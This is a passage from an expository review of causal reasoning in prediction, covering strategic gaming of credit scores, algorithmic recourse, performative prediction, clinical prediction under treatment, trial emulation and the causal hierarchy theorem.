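According to the published graph of the tunnel, the stable blanket seemed to contain only the colour settings of the light. But readings from different sensors remained correlated after the researchers accounted for colour, which is inconsistent with that graph. They suspect a confounder such as background light. With this confounder added to the graph, the stable blanket also includes the sensors at the second position. Stabilized classification, a procedure that needs no graph, selected exactly this larger set from data collected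 in three training settings. Its predictor tied for the lowest error once the follower had about five settings to choose from. The follower could noticeably shift the average prediction only when the leader used every feature.

Stabilized classification looks for sets of features whose relation to the outcome is the same in every training setting. This can fail if people later do something that nobody did in any of those settings. If the data came from three hospitals where nobody had heard of the fever drug, the relation between fever and the outcome would appear invariant. A designer who suspects that people might take such a drug has information that isn't in the data.

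### The price of leaving a feature out

American credit scoring models used to count credit cards on which the applicant was only an "authorized user", able to spend but not liable for the debt. Companies began charging applicants $1,000 to $2,000 to be added, in name only, to a stranger's old and well-kept account. Kühne and colleagues cite an estimate that one such account would move 28% of subprime borrowers into a better credit category, although their repayment habits would stay the same.

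In 2007 the scoring company FICO announced that its next model would ignore authorized-user accounts. It was then warned that this might break a rule requiring lenders to consider accounts that applicants share with a husband or wife, since credit records don't show which authorized users are spouses. FICO instead gave the accounts less weight. Excluding them to prevent gaming would have made no statistically detectable difference to overall accuracy, but it would have made predictions significantly worse for applicants with two or fewer accounts of their own, who had little other evidence in their favour.

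Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, work out the trade-off for models that give each feature a weight and add up the results. They show that the expected squared error after people act splits into three parts:

error on the original population + error in predicting what people's actions do to Y + a constant.

The split holds only if the effects of people's actions are uncorrelated with their original features. A feature like fever reduces the first part and increases the second. The more people act, the more the second part matters, as with the 81% threshold in the vaccination example.

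They also distinguish three things that a decision-maker might want: accurate predictions after people act, better outcomes, and correct estimates of each feature's causal effect. One set of weights achieves all three if the model includes every feature that affects the outcome, but the aims can conflict if some causes are hidden.

Their example is a car insurer that sees whether customers own a car, drive a minivan or have a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. Only the licence and defensive driving directly reduce accident costs, by one unit each. Minivan drivers are often worried parents, so driving a minivan predicts safety without causing it. Buying a new car makes people drive more defensively to protect it, which lowers costs by two units. Learning to ride a motorcycle teaches people how riders behave, which lowers costs by one unit, but it also turns them into thrill-seekers,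 which raises costs by two.

The insurer can raise the average outcome by rewarding car ownership, even though owning a car doesn't itself prevent accidents. Rewarding minivans may help its forecasts but makes nobody safer. A motorcycle licence does reduce accidents, so rewarding it is correct in that sense, but the reward makes the roads more dangerous. With these numbers, the incentives that improve outcomes most would reward car ownership and penalise the licence, with the reward twice as large as the penalty.

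This is a problem for the advice to build models from causes alone. A licence is a cause, but the only way to get one is to take the riding course, which also changes how defensively someone drives, and the insurer can't see that. Taking the course is not a clean intervention on the licence, in the first section's sense, because it affects the outcome by another route. The invariance of direct causes fails too, because the model leaves out defensive driving, which is a direct cause.

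Shavit and colleagues suggest that the insurer find good incentives by experiment. It would give one group of customers no incentive and reward a different feature in each of the other groups, then compare accident costs. It wouldn't need to know what the hidden features are. This is consistent with Miller and colleagues' earlier proof that designing good incentives requires causal knowledge, because the experiment would provide that knowledge. The insurer's prices would be less accurate during the experiment, and the method would suit outcomes that appear within months better than those that take a whole career to appear.

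### Keeping the features and restricting the advice

König and colleagues prefer to leave the model unchanged. They object to removing features because the ones people can game, such as symptoms, may also be the most informative. They also reject recommending only actions that both improve the outcome and produce a favorable prediction from the existing model. If an action would make someone qualified but the model would still classify them as unqualified, they think the institution should improve the model rather than withhold the advice.

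Four propositions explain why improvement should then lead to acceptance. The second, which underlies the others, is that if there are no hidden confounders, actions on causes of Y, the only kind that improvement-focused recourse recommends, leave P(Y | X) unchanged for an optimal model, even one that uses effects of Y as features. For example, vaccination reduces the number of people who fall ill, but 29.6% of vaccinated people with a fever are ill whether they chose the vaccine long ago or got it on the hospital's advice.

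The third proposition applies this result to averages. If a group of people are alike in every feature that the action doesn't affect, then after they act, the ordinary model's average prediction for them equals the true share who are qualified. This requires no hidden confounders and a model fitted to data that included people with the new combinations of features. A model fitted only to unvaccinated people, for example, would have no basis for predicting outcomes for vaccinated people.

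The first proposition concerns advice tailored to one person's original features. An ordinary model sees only the new ones and may disagree with the advice, so König and colleagues propose the predictor mentioned earlier, which takes both sets of features and the action:

P(Y = 1 | new features, old features, action).

Averaged over the new features the person might end up with, this prediction equals the probability of success stated in the advice. Computing it requires a full structural causal model. In a simulation with one effect feature, 77% of people were qualified after following advice designed to give a 75% chance of success. The predictor with the extra information accepted 79% of them. The ordinary model accepted 93%, well above the share who were qualified, which is better for applicants than for lenders.

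The fourth proposition is the acceptance bound from the previous section, which guarantees that at least 90% of people are accepted when they have a 95% chance of being qualified and the threshold is 50%. The bound requires the average prediction to be 95% too, which follows from the first and third propositions. It can't be higher in general, since 90% of people might have predictions of 100% and the rest exactly 50%.

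In the vaccination example, more vaccinated people get in than the bound guarantees. Suppose the hospital admits visitors who are more than 50% likely to be healthy, which excludes only unvaccinated people with a fever. Vaccinated people are 95% likely to be healthy, so the bound guarantees that at least 90% of them will get in. All of them do, because even those with a fever are 70% likely to be healthy. If the hospital required 90% instead, the bound would guarantee only (0.95 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 50%, but 86.5% of them would get in.

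These guarantees apply only to people who follow the advice. Others can still ignore it and take cough drops, so an institution that expects a lot of gaming may also have to restrict the features its model uses.

### Designing the model and the advice together

*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) combines the two choices. A lender scores people with a weighted sum of their features and advises each person to take the action that gives the largest increase in score after subtracting a penalty for effort. A causal graph determines how the action affects other features and the true outcome. The lender wants weights that give accurate predictions for people who have followed the advice. If a feature is easy to change but doesn't affect the outcome, a large weight on it will lead to large errors, so the lender has a reason to reduce that weight.

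With costs that grow with the square of the change, the best action has a simple form:

a = (κ/2) C⁻¹ G w,

where w holds the model's weights, C the costs of changing each feature, and G the way a change in one feature carries over to others. The number κ sets how strongly people respond. Because each set of weights produces its own data, this is a case of performative prediction. Avasarala and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges to a stable model if κ is small enough, and that this model is then close to the most accurate one. The limit on κ is stricter when changes spread further through the graph.

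The experiments used simulated loan applicants with seven features and records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. On the Taiwanese data, refitting settled within a few rounds at every strength of response (κ) tested. On the simulated data, it failed to settle when κ was 5 or more. The theory guaranteed that refitting would settle only for κ below about 0.00000001. After people acted, the stable models had lower errors than a model that ignored their responses, and the advantage grew with κ.

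The Taiwanese test was partly simulated. The clients' features were real, but the researchers generated the outcome scores with a logistic regression, estimated the strength of each causal link from correlations, and calculated how clients would respond. The comparison also measures prediction error, not how many borrowers became better at repaying.

A more basic limitation is that the formula for a doesn't contain the person's own features, so everyone gets the same advice and the whole population moves by the same amount. A scoring rule with a free constant term could correct for this by adjusting the constant, and reducing the weights on features that people can game would then not lower the squared error. The rule that Avasarala and colleagues study has no constant term. The idea may still be sound, because in real lending some people act and others don't, and a constant can't correct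 for that difference, but their model doesn't include it.

In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) avoid needing a graph by assuming that P(Y | X) stays the same after people change their features. Suppose job applicants can raise a test score by up to 10 points. If the extra points reflect no real learning, the employer should raise its cutoff by 10 points, and the same people will pass as before. If they do reflect real learning, Shrivastava and colleagues show that the best cutoff lies between the original and 10 points above it.

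That is a sensible result for skills and qualifications. But the assumption treats all the features together as invariant, which is false for symptoms. In the first fever example, it would mean that taking the drug lowers a person's risk of being ill from 47% to 2.4%.

### Can prediction and outcome be treated as one?

Beretta goes further than any of these results, writing that his predictive model takes account of causal relationships, so that Ŷ and Y can be treated "as a unified entity". This is true in his simulation of loan applicants because he built it so that the credit score is calculated from income, savings, and the size and length of the loan, which are also the score's only direct causes. An applicant who raises their income raises the score and the outcome together, since they are the same number.

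Outside a simulation, a causally aware predictor can at best match the true outcome on average. The model that used only vaccination gave the correct average risk in all three situations, but it couldn't predict which vaccinated people would fall ill. Even matching the average depends on further conditions.

One assumption is that no hidden confounder links the causes to the outcome. Suppose the vaccine in the example were useless, and vaccinated people fell ill less often only because cautious people both got the vaccine and avoided crowds. The records would look the same as if the vaccine worked. If everyone then got the vaccine, the model would predict a risk of 5%, but the true risk would stay at 10%. In the light tunnel, statistical tests revealed the missing confounder because it left correlations that the graph ruled out. With only vaccination and illness recorded, such tests couldn't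 reveal the mistake, and finding it would take a trial.

Each arrow in the graph must also point in the right direction. Someone who believed that fever caused the illness would include it in the model as a cause, and lowering the fever would still change the prediction without curing the illness. König and colleagues acknowledge that causal graphs are rarely available in practice and that the absence of hidden confounders is difficult to test. They add that the target may be vague, as in hiring, where people may disagree about what makes a good employee.

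Even a correct graph may not show how long an action takes to work. Suppose an unvaccinated visitor with a fever gets the vaccine at the hospital door. The two-feature model's prediction drops at once from 58.5% to 29.6%, but a vaccine doesn't cure an infection that someone already has. Although the visitor has acted on a real cause, the prediction is wrong because the model learned from people vaccinated before the outbreak. Kühne and colleagues cite a related finding that when car insurers monitor customers' driving for a limited period to set prices, people drive differently during that period and the predictions get worse.

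Beretta makes time a central concern. In his simulation, education improves the credit score more than income does, by 0.181 against 0.137 per unit of cost. If time were ignored, a loan applicant would therefore be advised to go to university. He proposes estimating the delay of each causal path and averaging the delays, weighted by each path's share of the effect. If one path carries three-quarters of an action's effect and takes one year, and another carries the rest and takes five, the average delay is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2 years. An applicant who needs a house within two months could then rule out the slow options.

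This helps people choose between actions, but it doesn't correct the prediction in the meantime. To correct it, a lender would also need to record when each change happened and fit the model to people who had made the change equally recently.

Finally, one person's outcome may depend on what other people do. Beretta gives the example of a public competition that selects the ten most competent entrants. A model could correctly learn that studying raises an entrant's chance of being selected. But if every entrant studies and gains five points, the same ten people win.

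## How can a model predict the outcome of each possible treatment?

A doctor choosing between two drugs for a patient needs two forecasts, one for each drug. An ordinary predictive model gives only one, which is the outcome to expect if the patient gets whatever care similar patients got in the past. *Prediction under intervention* means estimating, for each available treatment a,

E[Y(a) | X],

the average outcome that people with features X would have if all of them received a. If Y is 1 for a patient who dies within ten years and 0 for one who doesn't, this is the patient's ten-year risk under treatment a.

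### What has to be true of the records

The simplest source of such forecasts is a randomised trial, because an analyst can fit one model to each arm. But Keogh and van Geloven (2023) point out in *Prediction under interventions* that trials often have strict entry criteria, few patients and short follow-up. Developers therefore mostly use ordinary medical records, which contain each patient's outcome only under the treatment that patient received, written A. An analyst can still learn E[Y(a) | X] from these records if three conditions hold.

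- Consistency: Y = Y(a) for everyone with A = a. The recorded outcome of a patient who received a is the outcome that a would produce. This fails if one label covers different treatments, such as the same operation done by expert and novice surgeons.
- No unmeasured confounding: Y(a) is independent of A given X. Among patients with the same features, those who received a would do no better or worse under a than those who didn't. This fails if doctors choose treatments partly by something they don't record, such as how frail a patient looks.
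- Overlap: P(A = a | X = x) > 0 for every x. Some patients of each kind received each treatment. The pneumonia records came close to breaking this condition, since nearly all asthmatics went to intensive care.

Under these conditions,

E[Y(a) | X = x] = E[Y(a) | A = a, X = x] = E[Y | A = a, X = x].

The first step uses the absence of unmeasured confounding, and the second uses consistency. Overlap guarantees that there are patients to average over. The last expression contains only recorded quantities, so an analyst can estimate it. The analyst can detect poor overlap by counting patients, but can't confirm from the records that doctors used only recorded information.

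### Two ways to estimate it

Suppose a hospital has treated 2,000 patients for an infection. Half of them had severe cases, and doctors gave a new drug mostly to those patients.

| | Received drug | Survived | No drug | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 800 | 400 (50%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Mild | 200 | 180 (90%) | 800 | 640 (80%) |
| All | 1,000 | 580 (58%) | 1,000 | 720 (72%) |

One method is to fit a separate model to the patients who received each treatment, then apply both models to every new patient. If the only feature is whether a case is severe or mild, each model is a pair of survival rates. A severe case has a 50% chance of surviving with the drug and 40% without it, and a mild case has 90% and 80%. Half of the 2,000 patients are severe cases, so the average survival rate would be 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70% if everyone took the drug and 60% if nobody did.

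The other method is to reweight the patients. Each patient who received a counts 1 / P(A = a | X) times, to stand in for similar patients who didn't. Severe cases had an 80% chance of getting the drug, so each treated one counts 1.25 times. Mild cases had a 20% chance, so each treated one counts five times. The weighted survivors number 400 × 1.25 + 180 × 5 = 1,400 out of a weighted total of 2,000, or 70%. Without the drug, the figure is (80 × 5 + 640 × 1.25) / 2,000 = 60%. The method works because

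E[1(A = a) × Y / P(A = a | X) | X] = E[Y | A = a, X] × P(A = a | X) / P(A = a | X) = E[Y(a) | X],

where 1(A = a) equals 1 for patients who received a and 0 for the others.

The methods agree exactly here because the table is simple. With dozens of features, the first method depends on a good model of outcomes, and the second on a good model of how doctors choose treatments. The weights become unstable when overlap is poor, since a patient who got the drug despite having only a 1% chance of getting it counts as a hundred patients.

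Reweighting is useful when the finished tool can't use all the confounders. Suppose judging severity takes a scan that a small clinic doesn't have. If the developer drops severity and fits a model to each treatment group, the tool predicts 58% survival with the drug and 72% without it. If the developer also uses the hospital's scans to calculate weights, the tool predicts 70% with the drug and 60% without it, which are the right forecasts for a patient of unknown severity from the same population. The developer therefore needs records that include the confounders, even if the clinic won't have them.

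### When the same numbers call for the opposite decision

In the hospital's table, patients who got the drug survived more often in both severe and mild cases but less often overall, which is another case of Simpson's paradox. Severity influenced both who got the drug and who survived, so doctors should rely on the separate comparisons for severe and mild cases and use the drug.

The same numbers could come from a different study, in which a coin flip decided who got the drug and the first two rows separate patients whose blood pressure was high a week later from those whose blood pressure was normal. The drug then caused a lot of high blood pressure, which 80% of treated patients had, compared with 20% of the others. The causal graph has an arrow from the drug to blood pressure and another from blood pressure to survival. The bottom row is now the right one to use, because comparing patients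 with the same blood pressure would hide the main way the drug does harm. That row shows that the drug cuts survival from 72% to 58%, so doctors should not use it.

In slides published by UCLA, Pearl uses pairs of cases like this to argue that no statistical criterion can keep an analyst from consulting the wrong table. Choosing the right groups requires causal knowledge, as it did in Cartwright's Berkeley example. Here the analyst has to know what happened before the treatment and what the treatment changed.

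### How often do records agree with trials?

If the hospital had never recorded severity, its data would suggest that the drug lowers survival by 14 percentage points, when it really raises survival by 10. When a treatment has the same effect in both groups, the error has a simple form:

apparent effect = true effect + (effect of confounder on outcome) × (difference in confounder between treated and untreated)

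= 10 + (−40) × (0.8 − 0.2) = −14 points.

Collecting data on more patients doesn't shrink the second term and only makes the hospital more confident in the wrong answer. The term would be smaller if severity and treatment were less strongly linked. If 55% of treated patients and 45% of untreated ones had been severe cases, the error would have been 4 points and the drug would still have looked helpful.

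Researchers can measure such errors by using records to imitate a trial whose result is known. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, by Wang and Schneeweiss, describes the largest early effort, the RCT-DUPLICATE project of 2023, which imitated 32 drug trials using US insurance claims. The team copied each trial's entry rules, treatments and outcome as closely as the claims allowed. They then matched patients who had the same estimated chance of starting each drug, based on more than 100 characteristics.

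The correlation between the trials' results and the results from the claims data was 0.82. It was 0.93 in the 16 cases where the team could imitate the trial closely, and 0.53 in the other 16. The team devised this split after the main analysis, so the 0.93 may overstate the agreement. They had also picked trials that seemed suited to claims data.

A few individual results show what adjustment can and can't do. The figures are ratios of event rates, and a ratio below 1 favours the drug under study.

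| Trial | Condition | Trial result | Claims, unadjusted | Claims, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER | Diabetes | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| HORIZON-PFT | Osteoporosis | 0.59 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| PARADIGM-HF | Heart failure | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| IMPACT | Chronic lung disease | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

Adjustment removed most of the error for LEADER and HORIZON-PFT but only a little for IMPACT, where the adjusted estimate still suggested harm (confidence interval 1.04 to 1.23). One plausible reason is that doctors gave the stronger treatment to patients who were sicker in ways the claims data didn't capture. But Wang and Schneeweiss caution that chance, unmeasured confounding and differences in design are hard to separate.

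A broader review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), found weaker agreement across 106 such comparisons from 49 studies. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 that imitated their trials more closely. On average, the emulations did not clearly err in one direction. Agreement was worse when the two groups of patients differed at the start, when a drug took time to work, or when the records captured the outcome poorly.

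Most of these researchers could look up the trial results before they began, and only about a third of the 49 studies had a publicly registered protocol. RCT-DUPLICATE included two trials whose results hadn't yet been reported when the team produced its estimates. Both estimates were close to the eventual results (0.91 against 0.98, and 1.35 against 1.28), although one of the trials was too small to be very informative.

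All of these comparisons concern a drug's average effect. A forecast for one patient requires the drug's effect in people with that patient's features. That effect is harder to estimate, and few trials are large enough to check the estimate.

### Taking the effect from a trial

Effects estimated from records can be wrong even in direction, so some developers use records only to predict risk and take the treatment's effect from trials. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (Lin, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) found 13 health studies that had developed methods for predicting outcomes under different treatments. Ten estimated everything from observational data. The other three took treatment effects from outside sources, as in PREDICT, a breast cancer survival model that uses effects from clinical trials.

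Blood-pressure drugs show why a developer might prefer this. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* describes Jane, an imaginary 65-year-old with type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140 mmHg. Although trials show that blood-pressure drugs lower the risk of cardiovascular disease, an ordinary model fitted to British medical records puts her ten-year risk at 15.32% if she isn't taking them and 17.68% if she is.

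The wrong sign likely has a second cause, besides doctors' tendency to prescribe the drugs to people already at higher risk. The model includes current blood pressure, so it compares people with the same reading. Someone whose reading is 140 on the drugs would have a higher one without them, and may have had high blood pressure for years. Holding the reading fixed also removes the benefit the drugs produce by lowering it, so the coefficient mostly reflects the treated person's worse history.

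The simplest repair is to fix the drug's coefficient at the value from trials and fit the rest of the model around it:

log hazard = f(X) + β_trial × A,

where the hazard is the rate of new cases among people who are still free of the disease. This gives Jane a risk of 17.25% without the drugs and 12.79% with them. But suppose she starts treatment and returns three months later with a blood pressure of 120. The model now predicts 11.05%, although nothing has happened except the improvement it had already forecast. It has counted the drug's benefit once through β_trial and again through the lower reading.

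One solution is to keep entering Jane's blood pressure from before treatment. Her risks are then 17.54% and 13.01% at both visits. This works for one or two drugs but becomes hard to manage when patients might also take statins, lose weight or change their diet.

The researchers' *two-component model*, published in February 2026, handles many changes at once. At a later visit,

log hazard = b(M at first visit, other features now) + β × (M now − M at first visit),

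where M stands for the risk factors that people can change, namely blood pressure, cholesterol and body mass index (BMI). The first part, b, is an ordinary predictive model. It can use the fact that someone already takes blood-pressure drugs as a sign of higher risk, wrong sign and all, because nobody uses b to work out the effect of a change. The second part does that, with values of β derived from trials and other published studies.

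Jane's risk at her first visit is 16.88%. Each 1 mmHg reduction in blood pressure divides the hazard by 1.025, so a reduction of 20 mmHg, to 120, multiplies the hazard by 1/1.025²⁰, or about 0.61, and lowers her risk to 10.74%. If she instead loses enough weight to lower her BMI from 30 to 25 and her cholesterol falls by 1 mmol/L, her risk is 12.80%. Adding a drug that lowers her blood pressure to 130 mmHg would then reduce her risk to 10.18%.

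The researchers fitted and tested the models on the records of four million people. When they used trial-based coefficients for all three risk factors throughout the model, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 0.5 percentage points. The two-component model reduced this gap to 0.1 percentage points.

One drawback is that a clinic must keep the values from Jane's first visit for as long as it uses the model. The model also attributes every later change in her risk factors to something she did, not to ageing. And it assumes that a given fall in blood pressure is equally beneficial whether a pill or exercise produces it, which may not be true.

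Trial results may also need converting before they can be used in such a model. Suppose a treatment multiplies the odds of recovery by 4 in two groups of equal size, raising recovery from 20% to 50% in one and from 50% to 80% in the other. In the two groups combined, recovery rises from 35% to 65%, an odds ratio of about 3.4. That is the correct odds ratio for a trial to report for the whole population, but a model that includes the group as a feature should use 4. The researchers acknowledge that many of the effects they imported have this problem.

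### Checking forecasts of treatments that patients didn't receive

In the hospital example, correct forecasts of survival without the drug are 40% for severe infections and 80% for mild ones. But many of the patients took the drug, so 48% of all severe cases and 82% of all mild ones survived. An ordinary test compares forecasts with these outcomes, so a correct model looks too pessimistic. A model that predicts 48% and 82% looks perfect, even though these are not the survival rates with the drug or without it.

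Testing the forecasts only on untreated patients still gives the wrong AUC, here because those patients were mostly mild cases. The model's AUC among them is (640/720 + 120/280) / 2 = 0.66, but it would have been (800/1,200 + 600/800) / 2 = 0.71 if nobody had taken the drug. Giving each untreated patient the same weight as before produces the correct figure.

Keogh and van Geloven extend this idea to treatments that last for years. To check forecasts for "never treated", they follow each patient only until treatment starts. Those who remain untreated then receive a weight of

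1 / (P(untreated at visit 0) × P(untreated at visit 1) × …),

where each probability depends on the patient's condition and treatment up to that visit. Someone who had a 90% chance of remaining untreated at one visit and a 50% chance at the next counts 1 / 0.45, or about 2.2 times. From the weighted patients, one can calculate calibration, the Brier score and the c-index, a version of AUC for outcomes that happen at different times.

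In simulations that also generated the outcomes with everyone treated or everyone untreated, the weighted measures matched the true values, but the unweighted ones often didn't. In simulations that violated one of the weighted method's assumptions, its error was still smaller than the unweighted method's in 58 of 64 comparisons.

They also applied the method to 43,190 people on the US waiting list for a liver. Their model predicted the risk of dying, or of becoming too ill to stay on the list, within three years. The average predicted risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one, and both figures were within about 6% of the weighted outcomes. The c-index was 0.749 for predictions without a transplant but only 0.561 with one. The model can therefore help identify who most needs a liver, but it is of little help in identifying who would do best after receiving one.

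The method needs enough patients who stay on each treatment. When the developers of the two-component model tried it, their model appeared poorly calibrated, but a few patients had such large weights that the test was unreliable. The same weights gave treatment effects in the wrong direction, which suggests unmeasured confounding. Their main check avoided this problem by assuming that the imported effects were correct, so it couldn't test whether they were.

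### What if the model changes after a trial?

A randomised trial of the tool itself avoids these assumptions, but developers often update a model soon after its trial ends and can't run a new trial each time. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use the old trial to put upper and lower bounds on the new model's effect.

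Their example is a model that suggests diagnoses to radiologists. They assume that a correct suggestion never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one would. They also assume that doctors rely more on a model that is usually right about a given type of patient. Its correct suggestions therefore help at least as much as another model's, and its wrong ones do at least as much harm.

Suppose 1,000 patients in the old trial had their scans read with the old model. The new model gives the same diagnoses for 900 of them, all of one type, and 810 of these survived. The other 100 were of a type that the old model always got wrong and the new one gets right, and 60 of them survived. With the new model, the 900 should do as well as before and at least 60 of the 100 should survive, so overall survival would be between 87% and 91%, compared with 87% under the old model. Without the assumption about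 correct suggestions, any number of the 100 might survive, and the range would be 81% to 91%.

Data from a trial of several models can contradict these assumptions. If patients did better on average when their doctors saw a wrong suggestion than when they saw a correct one, the first assumption is false. Even if they didn't, the assumption could still be false, particularly for future models. So far Zhang and colleagues have tried the method only in a partly simulated study, where it gave narrower ranges than an earlier method.

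The approach suits diagnosis, where a suggestion doesn't change which disease the patient has, but not a model that warns of a preventable event, because a successful warning prevents the event.

### Trials of the tools themselves

A trial of a tool also tests whether doctors use it. In ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), a risk score for emergency patients had an AUC of 0.84, at least as good as clinicians' intuition. But doctors changed their treatment plan for only one of the 644 patients whose scores they saw. Admissions and length of stay were about the same as in the control group.

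PETRUSHKA, a tool for choosing an antidepressant, comes closer to prediction under intervention. In *Personalise antidepressant treatment for unipolar depression*, Tomlinson, Furukawa and colleagues (2019) planned for it to combine individual patients' data from drug trials with health records, which cover longer periods and more typical patients. The tool would estimate each patient's expected outcome under each drug and rank the drugs according to which side effects the patient most wanted to avoid.

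*A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder* (Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues, March 2026) reports the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 540 people in Brazil, Canada and the UK to the PETRUSHKA tool or to usual care. After eight weeks, 17% of the PETRUSHKA group had stopped taking the prescribed drug, compared with 27% of the usual-care group. After 24 weeks, the PETRUSHKA group averaged 7.1 on a 27-point depression scale, compared with 9.2 for usual care.

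The depression scores are weaker evidence, because only about half the participants provided them at 24 weeks. Participants also knew which group they were in, and someone who believes a drug was chosen specially for them may persist with it longer. The trial tested the forecasts together with asking patients which side effects they minded, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from each.

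A tool can also help without predicting the outcome of each treatment. CONCERN, an early warning system for hospital patients, calculates risk partly from how often nurses check on someone, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. Those checks, like a fever, are an effect of the patient's condition. Yet in a trial published in 2025, which randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions, fewer patients died in units with the system (0.55%) than in the others (0.95%), NEJM Journal Watch reports. That is one fewer death for every 250 patients. Probably, staff already knew what to do for a deteriorating patient and the score prompted them to do it sooner.

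An earlier warning doesn't always help. ACDIS's *AI-triggered nephrology consult fails to prevent acute kidney injury in trial* describes a Chicago trial in which a risk score automatically triggered a visit from a kidney specialist. Among 180 patients, the visits did not prevent rises in creatinine, a blood marker of kidney damage. Every patient in the trial scored above the threshold, so the result can't show whether the visits would have helped patients chosen in some other way.

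## Would a much better predictor learn the causes by itself?

To predict the outcome of each treatment, a developer needs a source of causal knowledge, such as a list of confounders or an effect size from a trial. A good enough predictor might seem to make this unnecessary, because if its training data included people's actions and the results, it could forecast the result of the next action as it forecasts anything else. A patient could then ask for one forecast with a drug and one without it, and take the drug if the first was better.

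The most ambitious predictor would simulate each patient in full detail. A doctor could give the drug to simulated patients, withhold it from copies of them, and count the deaths. This would give correct answers to causal questions, but only because the simulation contained an accurate causal model of the human body. Anyone able to build it would already know what the drug does. Real predictors learn from incomplete records of things their designers don't fully understand.

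Some of the disagreement is about the word "prediction". In ordinary speech, "you will feel better if you take this" is a prediction. In machine learning, a predictive model normally estimates P(Y | X), and actions have no special status in that formula. Someone who wants to use only prediction can add a feature that records whether a person set X from outside. In the barometer example,

P(storm | low reading, nobody touched the barometer) = 0.70

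P(storm | low reading, somebody forced it down) = 0.18.

These are ordinary conditional probabilities, and both are correct. With the extra feature, do(X = x) is shorthand for the second kind. But if nobody in the records ever forced a barometer down, the predictor has no cases from which to estimate the 0.18. Knowing the order of events doesn't help either, since the barometer falls before the storm arrives.

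### One forecast, two opposite treatment effects

*2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) studies what a decision-maker can learn from an ordinary forecast. Suppose a model predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. If the past patients in its records had minimal treatment, a heavy treatment might extend this patient's life. If they had the heaviest treatment available, palliative care might be kinder. The right decision therefore depends on how the past patients were treated, which the forecast doesn't show.

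In an example from the paper's appendix, even a perfectly calibrated model leaves open whether a treatment helps or harms. To put it in medical terms, let X be a patient's health score, A the dose of a drug above or below the standard dose, and Y an outcome for which higher is better. Then

Y = X + b × A + noise,

where b is the effect of one extra unit of the drug. The table compares two worlds for a patient with X = 1.

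| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average dose in the past | 1 above standard | 1 below standard |
| Effect of one extra unit (b) | +1 | −1 |
| Forecast from past patients | 1 + (1 × 1) = 2 | 1 + (−1 × −1) = 2 |
| Expected outcome with one extra unit | 2 | 0 |
| Expected outcome with the standard dose | 1 | 1 |

In both worlds the best forecast is X + 1, and the outcomes vary around it by the same amount. Nobody could tell the worlds apart by collecting more data on X and Y, but doctors should give the extra unit in World 1 and not in World 2.

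An accurate forecast can make a doctor's decision worse. Suppose World 1 is the real one, and a doctor at first correctly expects the extra unit to help but wrongly believes that past doses averaged one unit below standard. From the forecast of 2, the doctor reasons that 2 = 1 + b × (−1), so b must be −1. The doctor therefore gives the standard dose, and the patient's expected outcome is 1 instead of 2. If the model's developers had disclosed the true average dose, the doctor would have calculated b = 1 and given the extra unit.

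The paper's main experiments use a similar but more realistic set-up. A simulated doctor chooses between doses of 10 and 20 after seeing a forecast from a model fitted to 1,000 past patients. The higher dose actually adds about 10 months of life, and the doctor gives it if the expected gain is more than 5 months. Nyberg and colleagues made the doctor wrong about one thing at a time. When the doctor was wrong only about the drug's effect, seeing the forecast corrected the mistake and patients did better. When the doctor was wrong about how past patients had been dosed, patients could do worse than if the doctor had seen no forecast.

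The simulated doctors updated their beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule, so better reasoning would not have prevented the harm. Real doctors don't reason this way, and the simulations cover only simple linear equations and a single forecast per doctor. The simulations show that harm is possible under favourable conditions, but not how common it is.

### When the records include the treatment

The model in the two-worlds example was not given data on doses. If it had been, it could have learned the drug's effect, because doses varied independently of patients' health. That supports giving predictors data on actions. But recording the treatment isn't enough if something unrecorded influences who gets it.

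Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with only two recorded variables, treatment and recovery. In the first version, the treatment does nothing. A coin flip decides who gets it, and half the patients recover either way. In the second version, four kinds of patient are equally common, but the records don't show which kind each patient is.

| Kind of patient | Treated in practice | Recovers in practice | Recovers if everyone gets treatment |
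|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | No | No | Yes |

Both versions produce the same records. Half the patients get the treatment, and half of each group recovers. A perfect predictor would therefore give everyone a 50% chance of recovery, with or without treatment. Yet treating everyone would leave the recovery rate at 50% in the first version and raise it to 75% in the second, because doctors in the second version had been withholding the treatment from the patients it would help.

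A predictor that favours simple explanations would probably choose the first version, which doesn't require such an unlucky pattern of treatment. That would be a reasonable guess, but the data alone wouldn't confirm it. In the simulated subscription business, a preference for simplicity led the model to rely on advertising, which had no effect on renewals.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this problem is general in their *causal hierarchy theorem*, which concerns Pearl's three levels of seeing, doing and imagining. For any structural causal model, there is another that produces exactly the same observations but predicts different effects for interventions. If the variables are correlated, one such model has a single hidden factor driving all of them, so changing one variable has no effect on the others.

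Experiments have a similar limit. Suppose that in a trial, half of the patients who take a drug survive, and so do half of those who don't. The results would be the same whether the drug does nothing or saves everyone who would have died and kills everyone who would have lived. A patient who took the drug and died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have lived without it in the second.

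There are exceptions at this level. For example, if Y always copies X exactly, observations and experiments together are also enough to answer every question about what would have happened. The theorem holds for "almost all" causal models in the sense that a model picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

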